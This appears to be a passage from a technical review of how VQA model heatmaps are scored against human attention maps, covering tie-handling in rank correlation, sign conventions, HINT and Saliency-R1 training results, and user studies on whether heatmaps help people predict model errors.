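Breaking the ties at random leaves the expected covariance unchanged, because the random order within each group has nothing to do with the heatmap. But the human ranks now run from 1 to $n$ as well, so their standard deviation rises to about $n/\sqrt{12}$, and the expected score is

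$$E[\rho_{\text{random}}] = 6p(1-p)\,\left(\text{AUC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

The table gives the score of a perfect heatmap, with AUC = 1.

| Share of the picture marked ($p$) | Average ranks | Ties broken at random (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

A heatmap that picks out a small object perfectly can therefore score 0.14, while a much less accurate heatmap can score higher when the question concerns half the picture. The rule for ranking ties matters most for small regions, where using average ranks more than doubles the score.

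This makes published scores on outlined regions hard to interpret. Park and colleagues report 0.3423 for their explanation map on VQA-X, probably with tied cells in random order. If every outline were a strict mask covering a quarter of the picture, that score would correspond to an AUC of about 0.80. If the outlines covered 15%, it would correspond to a nearly perfect AUC of about 0.95. If they covered less than about 13%, no heatmap could reach 0.3423 on average. Score differences between datasets may also come partly from how much of each picture people marked.

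VQA-X maps are not strictly binary, though. Besides the intermediate values that shrinking produces along the edges, merging can add more levels. For their published illustrations, Park and colleagues merged and normalised each image's three outlines, which gives a cell a higher value when more people marked it. The formula extends to such cases. If $t_k$ is the share of cells in the $k$-th group of tied cells, a perfect heatmap scores

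$$\rho_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{1-\sum_k t_k^3}, \qquad E[\rho_{\text{random}}] = 1-\sum_k t_k^3$$

Suppose nobody marked 75% of the cells, one person marked 15%, two people marked 5%, and all three marked 5%. A perfect heatmap would score 0.76 if tied cells share their average rank and 0.57 if ties are broken at random. Against a binary human mask covering a quarter of the picture, it would score 0.75 and 0.56. Merging several people's outlines changes the score little because the unmarked area remains one large tie.

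The same reasoning applies to VQA-HAT, where the largest tie is usually the area that a worker left blurred. Das and colleagues broke this tie at random by adding tiny noise to the human maps. If a worker leaves a share $u$ of the cells untouched and sharpens the rest to different degrees, a second, identical map would score only about $1-u^3$ on average. For $u = 0.75$ that is 0.58. The reported agreement between people is 0.623, so on this reasoning workers must have left at most 72% of the cells untouched on average. The human ceiling therefore depends on both how much of the picture people sharpened and how far they agreed on where.

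AUC does not have this problem. Bylinskii and colleagues describe a common implementation that also adds a tiny random value to every pixel, to break up large uniform areas in the saliency map. Ordering tied pixels at random gives the same expected AUC as counting each tied pair as half right, so researchers who use either rule should get about the same score.

### Ties broken by position

A program that ranks cells by sorting and then numbering them gives tied cells different ranks. Many sorting functions leave tied items in their stored order, usually row by row from the top left. Untouched cells then seem to grow steadily more important towards the bottom of the picture, although neither the person nor the model produced that gradient.

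If both maps have many ties, they share this false gradient and seem to agree more than they do. In the 4×4 example, the correlation is −0.32 with average ranks and averages −0.19 when ties are broken at random, but it is −0.02 when tied cells are ranked by position. The effect is much larger for sparse maps. Suppose two maps on a large grid each highlight 5% of the cells, spread evenly down the picture, and share no highlighted cells. Average ranks give a correlation of −0.05, while ranking by position gives about 0.80.

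If only the human map has ties, the false gradient raises the score of a heatmap with higher values near the bottom of the picture and lowers the score of one with higher values near the top.

File formats can also create ties. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that JPEG images store only 8 bits per pixel and that compression can noticeably alter areas of low saliency. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so if a program scales a softmax map with a maximum of 0.30 to fill that range, every weight below about 0.0006 becomes zero. The heatmap looks the same, but many of its background cells may now be tied.

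### Blank heatmaps

When tied cells share their average rank, the formula divides zero by zero for a constant map, so the map has no score. This is appropriate because a constant map doesn't rank any cell above another. Breaking ties at random instead gives an expected score of zero, and breaking them by position gives the map the same score as a top-to-bottom gradient.

Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap when its weighted sum is negative in every cell, because the final ReLU sets them all to zero. The researcher must then either leave that question out or count its score as zero. Suppose 10% of a model's heatmaps are blank and the rest average 0.20. Leaving out the blank ones gives a mean of 0.20, while counting them as zero gives 0.18. That difference of 0.02 is larger than the 0.015 gap between the question-level map of HieCoAtt and the lower-scoring SAN-2 in the original study.

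### Positive, negative and absolute values

Heatmap methods often produce both positive and negative values, and the researcher has to decide what the negative ones mean before ranking the cells. The table shows a six-cell example calculated for this report. The cells are listed from most to least important in the human map, and their values in the signed heatmap are 5, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −6.

| Treatment of the heatmap | Values ranked | Rank correlation |
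|---|---|---|
| Signed values | 5, 3, 1, −2, −4, −6 | 1.00 |
| Negative values set to zero | 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.94 (average ranks) |
| Absolute values | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6 | −0.26 |
| Sign reversed | −5, −3, −1, 2, 4, 6 | −1.00 |

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a region that counts strongly against the answer ties with one that has no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues also map the regions that count against the answer, by reversing the sign of the gradients before the same calculation. They call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what those regions contain would make the model more confident of the answer. Any cell is above zero in at most one of the two heatmaps. Ranking the weighted sums before negative values are set to zero would keep positive and negative values in a single order, with far fewer ties.

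Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues took absolute values instead. They reasoned that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most, because small changes to them alter the model's confidence most. This makes sense for guided backpropagation, where the sign only shows whether raising a pixel's value would make the answer more or less probable. But for occlusion, absolute values mix evidence for the answer with evidence against it.

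The right treatment of sign depends on what the human map records. VQA-X annotators outlined what justified the answer, so positive evidence is the natural match. VQA-HAT workers uncovered whatever would help someone answer, which could include a region that makes a wrong answer less likely, so absolute values are easier to defend for that dataset.

Researchers can also replace negative scores before averaging. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares explanations of a sentence before and after small changes to its wording, and sets every negative Spearman coefficient to zero. The paper's stated reason is that negative values make no sense in this comparison and can misleadingly lower the average.

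If this rule were applied to human maps, uninformative heatmaps would score above zero on average, because negative correlations that arise by chance would be set to zero. On a 14×14 grid, the mean would rise from zero to about 0.03 if the cells are randomly ordered, and to about 0.06 if the maps consist of 2×2 blocks of similar cells. Negative scores are also meaningful, because they show that the heatmap tends to rank the regions marked in the human map below the rest.

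### How much the background counts

This example uses two invented heatmaps to show how much a rank correlation can depend on the order of unimportant background cells. The human map has no ties, and its top 10% of cells contain the evidence.

- Heatmap A ranks those cells at the top in exactly the right order and puts the other 90% in random order. Its expected score is 0.27.
- Heatmap B puts the evidence at the very bottom, below everything else, and orders the other 90% exactly as the human map does. Its score is 0.46.

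A is more useful for finding the evidence. A real heatmap is unlikely to be as extreme as B, but a smooth human map, such as an average of several people's gaze, ranks its background cells in some order, and a heatmap can score much higher by matching that order. In a VQA-HAT map with a large untouched area, the order within that area is random, so a heatmap can't match it, and the background adds noise and lowers the highest attainable score.

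Other measures weight a map's values differently. Bylinskii and colleagues note that high values largely determine AUC, so low values in the wrong places lower a saliency map's score only slightly. Pearson's correlation and NSS use the values themselves, so they depend on how strongly a map highlights each place.

Bylinskii and colleagues tested how much each measure penalises missing regions. They took the human fixation maps and set a random 75% of the pixels with above-average values to zero. They expressed each measure's drop in score as a share of the gap between its best attainable score and chance.

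| Measure | Loss after removing 75% of the salient pixels |
|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 17% |
| Pearson's correlation | 50% |
| NSS | 52% |
| AUC | 60% |
| Histogram intersection | 82% |

They did not run this test on Spearman's coefficient, which they mention only as a variant of Pearson's that compares ranks. They recommend Pearson's correlation or NSS for benchmarks that don't require saliency maps to be probabilities. Both measures keep the information about emphasis that ranking discards, but they also change with the softmax temperature, which is why Das and colleagues chose ranks.

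### When two measures disagree

If each map is a pile of earth with the same total weight, the earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one map into the other. Work is the weight moved times the distance it travels. In the 4×4 example, all the weight moves diagonally by one cell, so the distance is 1.41 cells, compared with 4.24 for moving everything from one corner to the opposite corner. By this measure the heatmap is close to the human map, although the rank correlation is −0.32.

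The two measures also gave conflicting results for a real model, PJ-X, which has separate maps for answering and explaining. Park and colleagues scored both maps with each measure in their 2016 preprint. A lower distance is better.

| Map | Distance, VQA-X | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Distance, ACT-X | Rank correlation, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single random point | 9.21 | −0.001 | 9.36 | 0.000 |
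| Uniform | 5.56 | 0.000 | 4.81 | −0.001 |
| Answering map | 4.24 | 0.228 | 6.44 | 0.039 |
| Explanation map | 4.31 | 0.313 | 3.80 | 0.374 |

On VQA-X, the answering map scores slightly better on earth mover's distance, but the explanation map scores clearly better on rank correlation. The difference in distance is 0.07, about a twentieth of the gap between the answering map and a uniform one. Park and colleagues give no standard error for it and reasonably describe the two maps as performing similarly on this measure. The difference in rank correlation is 0.085, with standard errors below 0.005. These results don't justify concluding that the answering map is better, but the claim that the explanation map is better depends on the choice of measure.

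The two measures conflict more on ACT-X. The answering map is slightly better than a uniform map by rank correlation but considerably worse by distance, 6.44 against 4.81. Similarly, neither the random point nor the uniform map contains any information about the image, and both have a rank correlation of about zero, but the random point's distance is nearly twice as large. The uniform map does better on distance because some of its weight is always near the outlined region, whereas a single point in the wrong place puts all the weight far away. Bylinskii and colleagues describe a related tendency of the earth mover's distance. If people looked at several places, it can favour a prediction between those places over one that hits only some of them.

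Changing the softmax temperature can also change the distance without affecting the ranks. Lowering it concentrates the map on its highest cell, which shortens the distance if that cell lies in the outlined region and may lengthen it if the cell lies far away. Some of the disagreement about PJ-X could therefore come from how concentrated its two maps are.

In the 2018 version, the explanation map also has the smaller distance on VQA-X (2.64 against 2.77), so the two measures agree. But Park and colleagues had changed the dataset, so this agreement does not show which measure was right about the earlier maps. The distances also cannot be compared between versions, because the grid for the uninformative baselines went from 20×20 to 14×14. The random point's distance on VQA-X fell from 9.21 to 6.71, roughly as expected if distance is counted in cells.

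### Rank correlation between explanations

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, argue that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate explanations based on attention. In such evaluations, researchers compare attention weights with another explanation method and treat agreement as a sign of faithfulness. Neely and colleagues tested this on text classifiers using Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently.

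For DistilBERT, a transformer, the explanation methods agreed little unless they were closely related. On movie reviews, Kendall's τ was 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and a method based on it, but only 0.11 between Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding words. On pairs of questions from Quora, τ was 0.003 between LIME and DeepLIFT, which is gradient-based like Integrated Gradients. Neely and colleagues got similar results with Spearman's and Pearson's correlations, so the low agreement isn't specific to Kendall's τ.

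If low agreement meant a poor explanation, at most one of these methods could be good, and we couldn't tell which. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, concludes that without an external reference, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

Selvaraju and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test Grad-CAM's faithfulness. On 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. These scores measure faithfulness only to the extent that the occlusion maps are themselves faithful.

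The objection applies less directly to human maps, because people's markings are an external reference for plausibility, whatever they show about faithfulness. But two points from the work on text still apply. *Order in the Court* points out that a few strongly positive or negative words usually decide whether a review is favourable, and that annotators may not know how to rank the others. Neely and colleagues also left out an existing benchmark of human annotations because they could not produce a ranking when people had not annotated every word. Researchers who use VQA-HAT have the same problem with every cell a worker left blurred, and they handle it with a tie rule.

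### What a paper should report

Bylinskii and colleagues recommend that a benchmark state its assumptions and the kind of map it expects, so that differences in format do not pass for differences between models. For rank correlation with human maps, a reader needs the following details to interpret or reproduce a score:

- **Grids.** The size of the heatmap as the model produced it, the size at which the researchers compared the maps, and the method of resizing. A second score on a coarser grid, such as 7×7 alongside 14×14, shows how much depends on exact position.
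- **Ties.** The rule for each map, the average share of tied cells, and the score a perfect heatmap would reach under that rule. For outlined regions, AUC is a useful addition.
- **Sign.** Whether a high value means evidence for the answer or influence in either direction, and whether the researchers took absolute values, set negative values to zero or changed negative correlations.
- **Blank heatmaps.** How many there were, and whether the average includes them.
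- **A measure that uses the values.** NSS or Pearson's correlation shows whether the heatmap emphasises the right places, and the earth mover's distance shows how far away its mistakes are. If the measures disagree, the paper should report all of them.
- **Code, with a test on known maps.** With average ranks, a human map should score 1 against itself and −1 against its own reverse, and a uniform map should have no score. If the code breaks ties at random, the first two scores will be closer to zero and the uniform map should average about zero. A uniform map with a clearly positive or negative average suggests that the code is ranking tied cells by position, and a human map that scores negatively against itself means that one of the two rankings is upside down.

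## Whether higher agreement goes with better models

Researchers who report that a model's heatmaps agree well with human maps often suggest that higher agreement goes with a better model. This could mean that agreement causes accuracy, so training a model to agree with people improves its answers. Agreement could also predict accuracy without causing it, for example because easy questions produce both right answers and human-like heatmaps. Or agreement could help people judge when to trust a model, which requires right answers to have visibly better heatmaps than wrong ones. Any one of these claims could be true of a model when the other two are false, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of study.

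### Training a model to agree with people

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained a VQA model to rank the parts of a picture by importance as people do. Their method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), starts from a trained UpDn model, which receives the picture as a list of boxes around objects. They turned each VQA-HAT map into one human importance value per box, using the formula that Ying and colleagues later adopted for VisFIS. The model's importance value for box $r$ is the gradient of the correct answer's score $o$ with respect to the numbers $P_i^r$ that describe the box, added up:

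$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P_i^r}$$

HINT then looks for pairs of boxes that the model and the human map put in opposite orders. If $S$ is the set of these pairs, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\sum_{(r',r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In an invented example, a picture has three boxes with human importance values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model's values for them are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The model wrongly ranks the first box below the other two, by 0.3 and 0.2, and these gaps add up to a ranking penalty of 0.5. The other two boxes are in the right order, so they add nothing to the penalty. Because the model's values are gradients, reducing the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, and this changes weights throughout the network.

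Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a version of a standard VQA dataset rearranged so that the common answers differ between training and testing. "Tennis" might be the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions in training and "volleyball" in testing, so a model that has memorised frequent answers does badly. With human maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. The rank correlation across boxes between the model's importance values and humans' rose from −0.09 to 0.18.

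The improvements in correlation and accuracy come from different training runs. The correlations are for the model trained on VQAv2, the standard dataset, and that model's accuracy barely changed (62.85% to 63.38%). The large gain in accuracy came from training on VQA-CP.

The paper also reports a result that counts against a simple link between agreement and accuracy. When the researchers applied the same ranking penalty to UpDn's attention weights instead of its gradients, accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that a model's attention weights can be high on the right regions even when its answer doesn't depend on them. In their tests, attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect of hiding each box, compared with 0.48 for gradients. On this account, agreement improves accuracy only if the heatmap reflects what the model uses, and HINT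 worked because gradients reflect this better than attention weights.

### The same gain from random cues

If HINT works because it directs the model to the right evidence, directing it to the wrong evidence should not help. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* by repeating the training with altered human maps. In one version they inverted the importance values, so the boxes people cared about least ranked highest. In two others they used random values, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on each pass through the data.

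They also tried a method that uses no maps. It keeps the usual training but adds a penalty for scoring any answer, right or wrong, above zero. The table gives the results for a fixed 1% of the training data, with rank correlations from VQA-CP.

| Training | Rank correlation with human maps | VQA-CP, test | VQA-CP, training | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 0.011 | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
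| HINT, human cues | 0.102 | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted cues | −0.005 | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 0.051 | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random cues | 0.057 | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| Penalty on all answers | −0.105 | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

All five kinds of extra training raised test accuracy by about eight points, and the one with the lowest agreement raised it most. The differences between the HINT versions were not statistically significant. On 90–92% of questions, a version trained on altered cues and the one trained on human cues were either both right or both wrong, so they probably improved for the same reason. Shrestha and colleagues found the same pattern with Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), a related method that uses regions derived from written explanations. It scored 49.1% with human cues and 49.1–49.2% with the altered ones.

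Their explanation is regularisation, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Every version had lower accuracy on the training data than UpDn alone. This helps on VQA-CP because the associations between questions and answers learned in training are misleading in the test.

The results for yes/no questions fit this account. "No" is the more common answer in VQA-CP's training data and "yes" in its test data. UpDn alone got only 41.1% of yes/no test questions right, which is worse than chance. HINT got 65.2% with human cues and about 67% with the altered cues. On questions that need neither a number nor a yes or no, human cues raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 47.5%. Judging from how these figures combine into the overall score, yes/no questions account for about 95% of HINT's gain. Any training that weakened the tendency to answer "no" would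 have produced most of that gain.

On VQAv2, where the frequent answers stay the same, forgetting them should lower accuracy, and accuracy fell for all the versions in the table. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain on VQAv2, but their procedure also continued ordinary training on questions without human maps. Supervising attention in the same way gave nearly the same result (63.24%), so there is little reason to credit the human maps for the gain.

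The content of the cues may still have mattered a little. On VQAv2, HINT lost 3.1 points with human cues, 4.1 with inverted cues and about 5 with random ones. For SCR, a difference appears only when the scores are split by question type. On VQA-CP questions that need neither a number nor a yes or no, it scored 48.0% with human cues, 46.4% with inverted cues and 45.1% with random ones. But the penalty on all answers, which uses no cues, reached 47.8% on these questions, so bad cues seem to have done some harm there, but this doesn't show that human cues helped. On yes/no questions, the order of SCR's scores was reversed.

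HINT with human cues improved grounding and had the highest rank correlation in the table. Shrestha and colleagues also counted how many correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the model's most influential box was among the three that people ranked highest. HINT with human cues did best among the HINT versions, but only 29.76% of its correct answers met this test, compared with 19.78% for SCR. The test is strict, because detectors often draw several overlapping boxes around one object and the model may rely on the one ranked fourth. Even so, most of the correct answers probably did not depend mainly on the evidence people marked.

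The training changed where the model was sensitive, and its accuracy rose, but the first change did not measurably cause the second. This result is limited to HINT and SCR on VQA-CP. It doesn't rule out that using the right evidence can make a model more accurate, especially since Reich and Schultz later found that models could pass other distribution-shift tests with bad grounding.

### Rewarding agreement in a current model

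Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, use agreement as a reward for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each training question the model writes eight responses, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A response earns points for being correct, for having the right format, and for alignment. To measure alignment, the researchers build a heatmap of how much each image patch contributed to the answer by way of the written reasoning. They then compute the share of the heatmap's total weight that falls inside a box that annotators drew around the relevant region:

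$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{heatmap weight inside the box}}{\text{heatmap weight in the whole image}}$$

Unlike a rank correlation, this measure does not depend on the order of the background cells. It also gives higher scores to concentrated heatmaps, provided they are concentrated in the right place.

The reward training used 8,080 questions and came after ordinary fine-tuning on about 273,000 worked examples. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The average scores are calculated from the paper's results on nine benchmarks.

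| Training | Heatmap weight inside the box | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.7% | 66.0 |
| Rewards for correctness and format | 25.3% | 67.1 |
| Reward for alignment only | Not stated | 68.0 |
| All three rewards | 30.1% | 68.6 |

Adding the alignment reward to the other two raised the average by 1.5 points. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, SalBench, in which the model must find the odd one out among similar objects. The model's score on SalBench rose from 56.5 to 63.7. Without SalBench, the average gain is about 0.8 points.

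The third row is more surprising because a reward that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right improved the model more than a reward for correctness and format did. Gong and colleagues take results like these as a sign that aligned heatmaps help the model focus on the regions that matter.

After the work on HINT, the obvious control is to reward the model for boxes in the wrong place. Gong and colleagues remove individual rewards, skip the fine-tuning, or build the heatmap in other ways, but they don't test random or inverted boxes. Some of the gain could therefore come from other effects of the reward. The researchers can compute a response's alignment only if it has the right format, so the alignment reward also trains the model to use that format. They also note that the trained model reasons more concisely than the fine-tuned one, whose responses were repetitive. Rewarding random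 boxes might have encouraged both changes.

A noise test gives some independent evidence that Saliency-R1 depends more than the original model on the region inside the box. Gong and colleagues added noise either to that region or to the rest of the image. The column headings in their results appear to be out of order. If they are reordered to fit the paper's description, moderate noise inside the box lowered accuracy by 10.0 points for the original model and 16.4 points for Saliency-R1. Stronger noise there lowered it by 20.3 and 25.5 points.

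The paper also states that background noise hurt Saliency-R1 less than the original model. But on the same reading, Saliency-R1 lost slightly more with moderate noise (8.0 points against 6.9) and the same amount with stronger noise (15.4 points). The comparison also doesn't show how much of the change came from the alignment reward, because it is with the original model, not with one trained on only the other two rewards.

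Saliency-R1 has better evidence than HINT had in 2019, because its gains appear on several ordinary benchmarks and not mainly on a test where forgetting raises the score. But it has not yet been tested with the control that overturned HINT's explanation. Gains in grounding may also not require human annotations. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for improving grounding that regularises a model's visual representations with noise and uses no human maps.

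### Comparing models with one another

Agreement might still predict accuracy even if training for it achieves little. If better models tended to find the same evidence as people, agreement would rise with accuracy. Das and colleagues saw a slight rise of this kind in 2016, but between only two VQA models.

A much larger comparison found the opposite for image classification, the task of naming what a picture shows. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with three datasets of human judgements, which covered where people find the important features of an image and how they use them to decide what it shows. The more accurate networks agreed less with people, and among the best ones agreement was still falling as accuracy improved.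 *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same comparison again, so it is not an independent replication, but it stresses that the trade-off appeared in all three datasets, one of which comes from the game ClickMe.

The two results don't directly contradict each other. Image classification involves no question, and a network can often identify the subject from texture or background that people would not mark. In VQA, the question may limit which parts of the image are useful. However, a comparison of 84 networks is much better evidence of a trend than a comparison of two.

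Despite the trade-off across networks, making a classifier agree more with people need not make it less accurate. Fel and colleagues also trained networks with a "neural harmonizer", which aligns their strategies with human ones, and report that it improved both agreement and accuracy. The downward trend across networks may therefore reflect how developers have raised accuracy, mostly by increasing scale. Finding out whether the human data caused the harmonizer's gain in accuracy requires training runs with inverted or random maps, as the experiments with HINT show.

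*VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) compared five VQA models with eye-tracking data from 49 people, recorded both while they read the question and while they viewed the image. The researchers chose VQAv2 questions that models struggle with and people find easy. They averaged the three gaze maps for each question and computed the rank correlation on a 14×14 grid, as Das and colleagues had. For the question text, they correlated the model's word weights with people's gaze on the words.

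| Model | Accuracy on VQAv2 | Agreement on the image | Agreement on the question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid features | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, region features | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

Four of the five models use region features, which describe boxes around objects. Among these four, agreement with human attention on the image rises with accuracy, which Sood and colleagues see as consistent with the trend that Das and colleagues reported. But the most accurate model, which uses a regular grid, has the lowest agreement on the image. Across all five models, the rank correlation between accuracy and agreement is 0 for the image and −0.2 for the text.

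Part of the gap between grid and region features may come from how the maps are made. To draw a map for a region-based model, the researchers put each box's weight back where the box lies in the image. Detectors place many boxes on prominent objects, so the map can highlight those objects even if the model weights all boxes equally, whereas equal weights on a grid produce a uniform map.

These scores are also much higher than those from 2016, but a map that marks only the centre of the image has a rank correlation of 0.473 with the VQA-MHUG gaze maps. The grid-based model scores only slightly higher, at 0.509, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the centre map's score is an average over individual participants. Sood and colleagues do not correct the models' scores for centre bias, and doing so could change the order of models whose scores are this close.

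*HumanVQA* includes a related comparison of eleven open models, some of which match images to text but don't generate text. To make each heatmap, the researchers hid random parts of the image many times, recorded how the score of the correct answer changed, and combined the results. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their heatmap measure was −0.41, which was not statistically significant.

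The measure is the share of the image where the heatmap is above the midpoint of its range, so it reflects how spread out the heatmap is, not how much it overlaps with gaze. The negative sign means that more accurate models tended to have more concentrated heatmaps. Two related Qwen models had the most concentrated heatmaps and were among the most accurate, while the other nine models showed no clear order. With only eleven models, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.6 in absolute value to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

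### Comparing questions within one model

Sood and colleagues also tested whether each model did better on the questions where its attention was more like people's, because an average over thousands of questions can hide such a relationship. They used ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a higher accuracy score changes with several factors at once. The factors were agreement on the text, agreement on the image, and the product of the two, which allows the effect of one to depend on the other.

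Agreement on the question text predicted accuracy in all five models, while agreement on the image did so in three (the grid-based MCAN, BAN and Pythia). Pythia's image result (|t| = 1.83) is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would leave two models.

The grid-based MCAN had the lowest average agreement with people on the image, but it showed the strongest relationship between that agreement and correct answers. It was more likely to be right when its attention was closer to people's. A researcher who had only the five models' averages would have concluded that agreement was irrelevant or harmful.

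The result for question text is hard to interpret because the regression includes the product of the text and image correlations. In such a regression, the coefficient for one factor describes cases in which the other is zero. Unless the researchers centred the values first, the text result describes questions with an image correlation of zero, but the models' average image correlations were between 0.51 and 0.60. The reported t-values measure how clearly each effect differs from zero, not how large it is. With almost 4,000 questions, a small effect can be highly significant.

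Sood and colleagues conclude that making models read questions more like people do will improve their performance. Their data support using agreement with human attention to predict performance, but not this causal claim. Short, simply worded questions might be easy to answer and also leave little room for people and models to attend to different words. Testing the claim would require comparing a model trained on human gaze over the text with the same model trained on shuffled gaze.

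Ray and colleagues found almost no relationship between agreement and correctness. Their model's attention maps had an average rank correlation with the VQA-HAT maps of 0.32 when the model answered correctly and 0.31 when it did not. These maps were an average over the last layer, a common choice for display. A single attention head that the researchers selected for telling right answers from wrong ones showed a somewhat larger gap, with 0.35 for correct answers and 0.31 for incorrect ones.

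Faithfulness may explain some of the difference between studies, since plausibility predicted correct answers in VisFIS only when explanations were faithful. Sood and colleagues and Ray and colleagues both used attention weights without testing their faithfulness, which could well vary between models.

### What users infer from a heatmap

People may treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right, whether or not it is one. Ray and colleagues showed online workers a picture, a question and the model's attention map, and asked them to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A separate group saw only the picture and the question. Workers earned a larger bonus for more accurate predictions, and five people judged each item.

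Workers expected a correct answer more often when the map pointed to the regions that people had sharpened in VQA-HAT. This was a poor guide, because relevance was almost the same for right answers (0.32) as for wrong ones (0.31). Workers who saw the maps predicted correctly 56.87% of the time, compared with 57.18% for those who did not. The difference is far smaller than the sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the maps had no measurable effect on the workers' accuracy.

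A rough calculation suggests that users could have learned little from a map's relevance about whether an answer was right. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and a user predicts "correct" whenever relevance is above some cut-off. The statistics Ray and colleagues report imply that relevance varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.28. With average relevance of 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, the best cut-off would give the right prediction about 51% of the time. For the selected attention head, with averages of 0.35 and 0.31, the figure would be about 53%. Workers did better than that without any map, presumably by judging how hard the question looked.

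Making the maps more human-like does not solve the problem. Ray and colleagues trained part of their system to predict the VQA-HAT maps, which raised relevance to 0.57 for right answers, compared with 0.54 for wrong ones. A user who trusted such maps would expect the model to be right nearly all the time. Users need a large difference in agreement between right and wrong answers, and average agreement can be high even when that difference is close to zero.

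To address this, the researchers added an "error map". They trained a separate module to predict when the VQA model would fail, then used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions behind that prediction. If the error map covers the same region as the attention map, the model may have attended to the right region but processed it incorrectly.

| What workers saw | All items | Model was right | Model was wrong |
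|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and question only | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Selected attention head and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Both combinations raised accuracy by about three points. With the selected attention head, workers got better only at spotting failures and got worse at recognising correct answers. With the human-like map, they improved on both. Since no group saw an error map alone, it isn't clear whether the attention maps contributed anything. Participants in Park and colleagues' study gained far more from PJ-X's explanations, but they also saw the correct answer.

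Other studies ask people which heatmaps they prefer, but don't test whether the heatmaps help them. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 42 workers pairs of heatmaps from captioning models, one trained with HINT and one without. Both heatmaps explained the same correct caption, so differences in the models' own captions could not affect the workers' choices. The workers found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of responses and the other in 33.1%. Yet on a standard measure of caption quality, HINT raised the score from 0.90 to 0.92 on one split of the data and lowered it from 1.06 to 1.04 on the other. Similarly, 12 volunteers gave ten of Saliency-R1's heatmaps an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, against 3.6 for the original model. These ratings show that people find the heatmaps more convincing, but not that they can better tell when the model is wrong.

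A heatmap can help predict whether a model's answer is correct without describing the model's reasoning. Ray and colleagues used a z-statistic to score how clearly each kind of map's relevance separated right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary attention maps scored 0.4. A fixed map highlighting the centre of every picture scored 2.35, because the model tended to be right when the relevant objects were in the middle. They then built a map that highlighted the centre when the separate module expected a correct answer and was random otherwise. It scored 14.51, far above any real attention map. The module's predictions were right about 70% of the time, so someone who knew how to read this map could predict the model's mistakes fairly well, but would learn nothing about which part of the picture the model had used.
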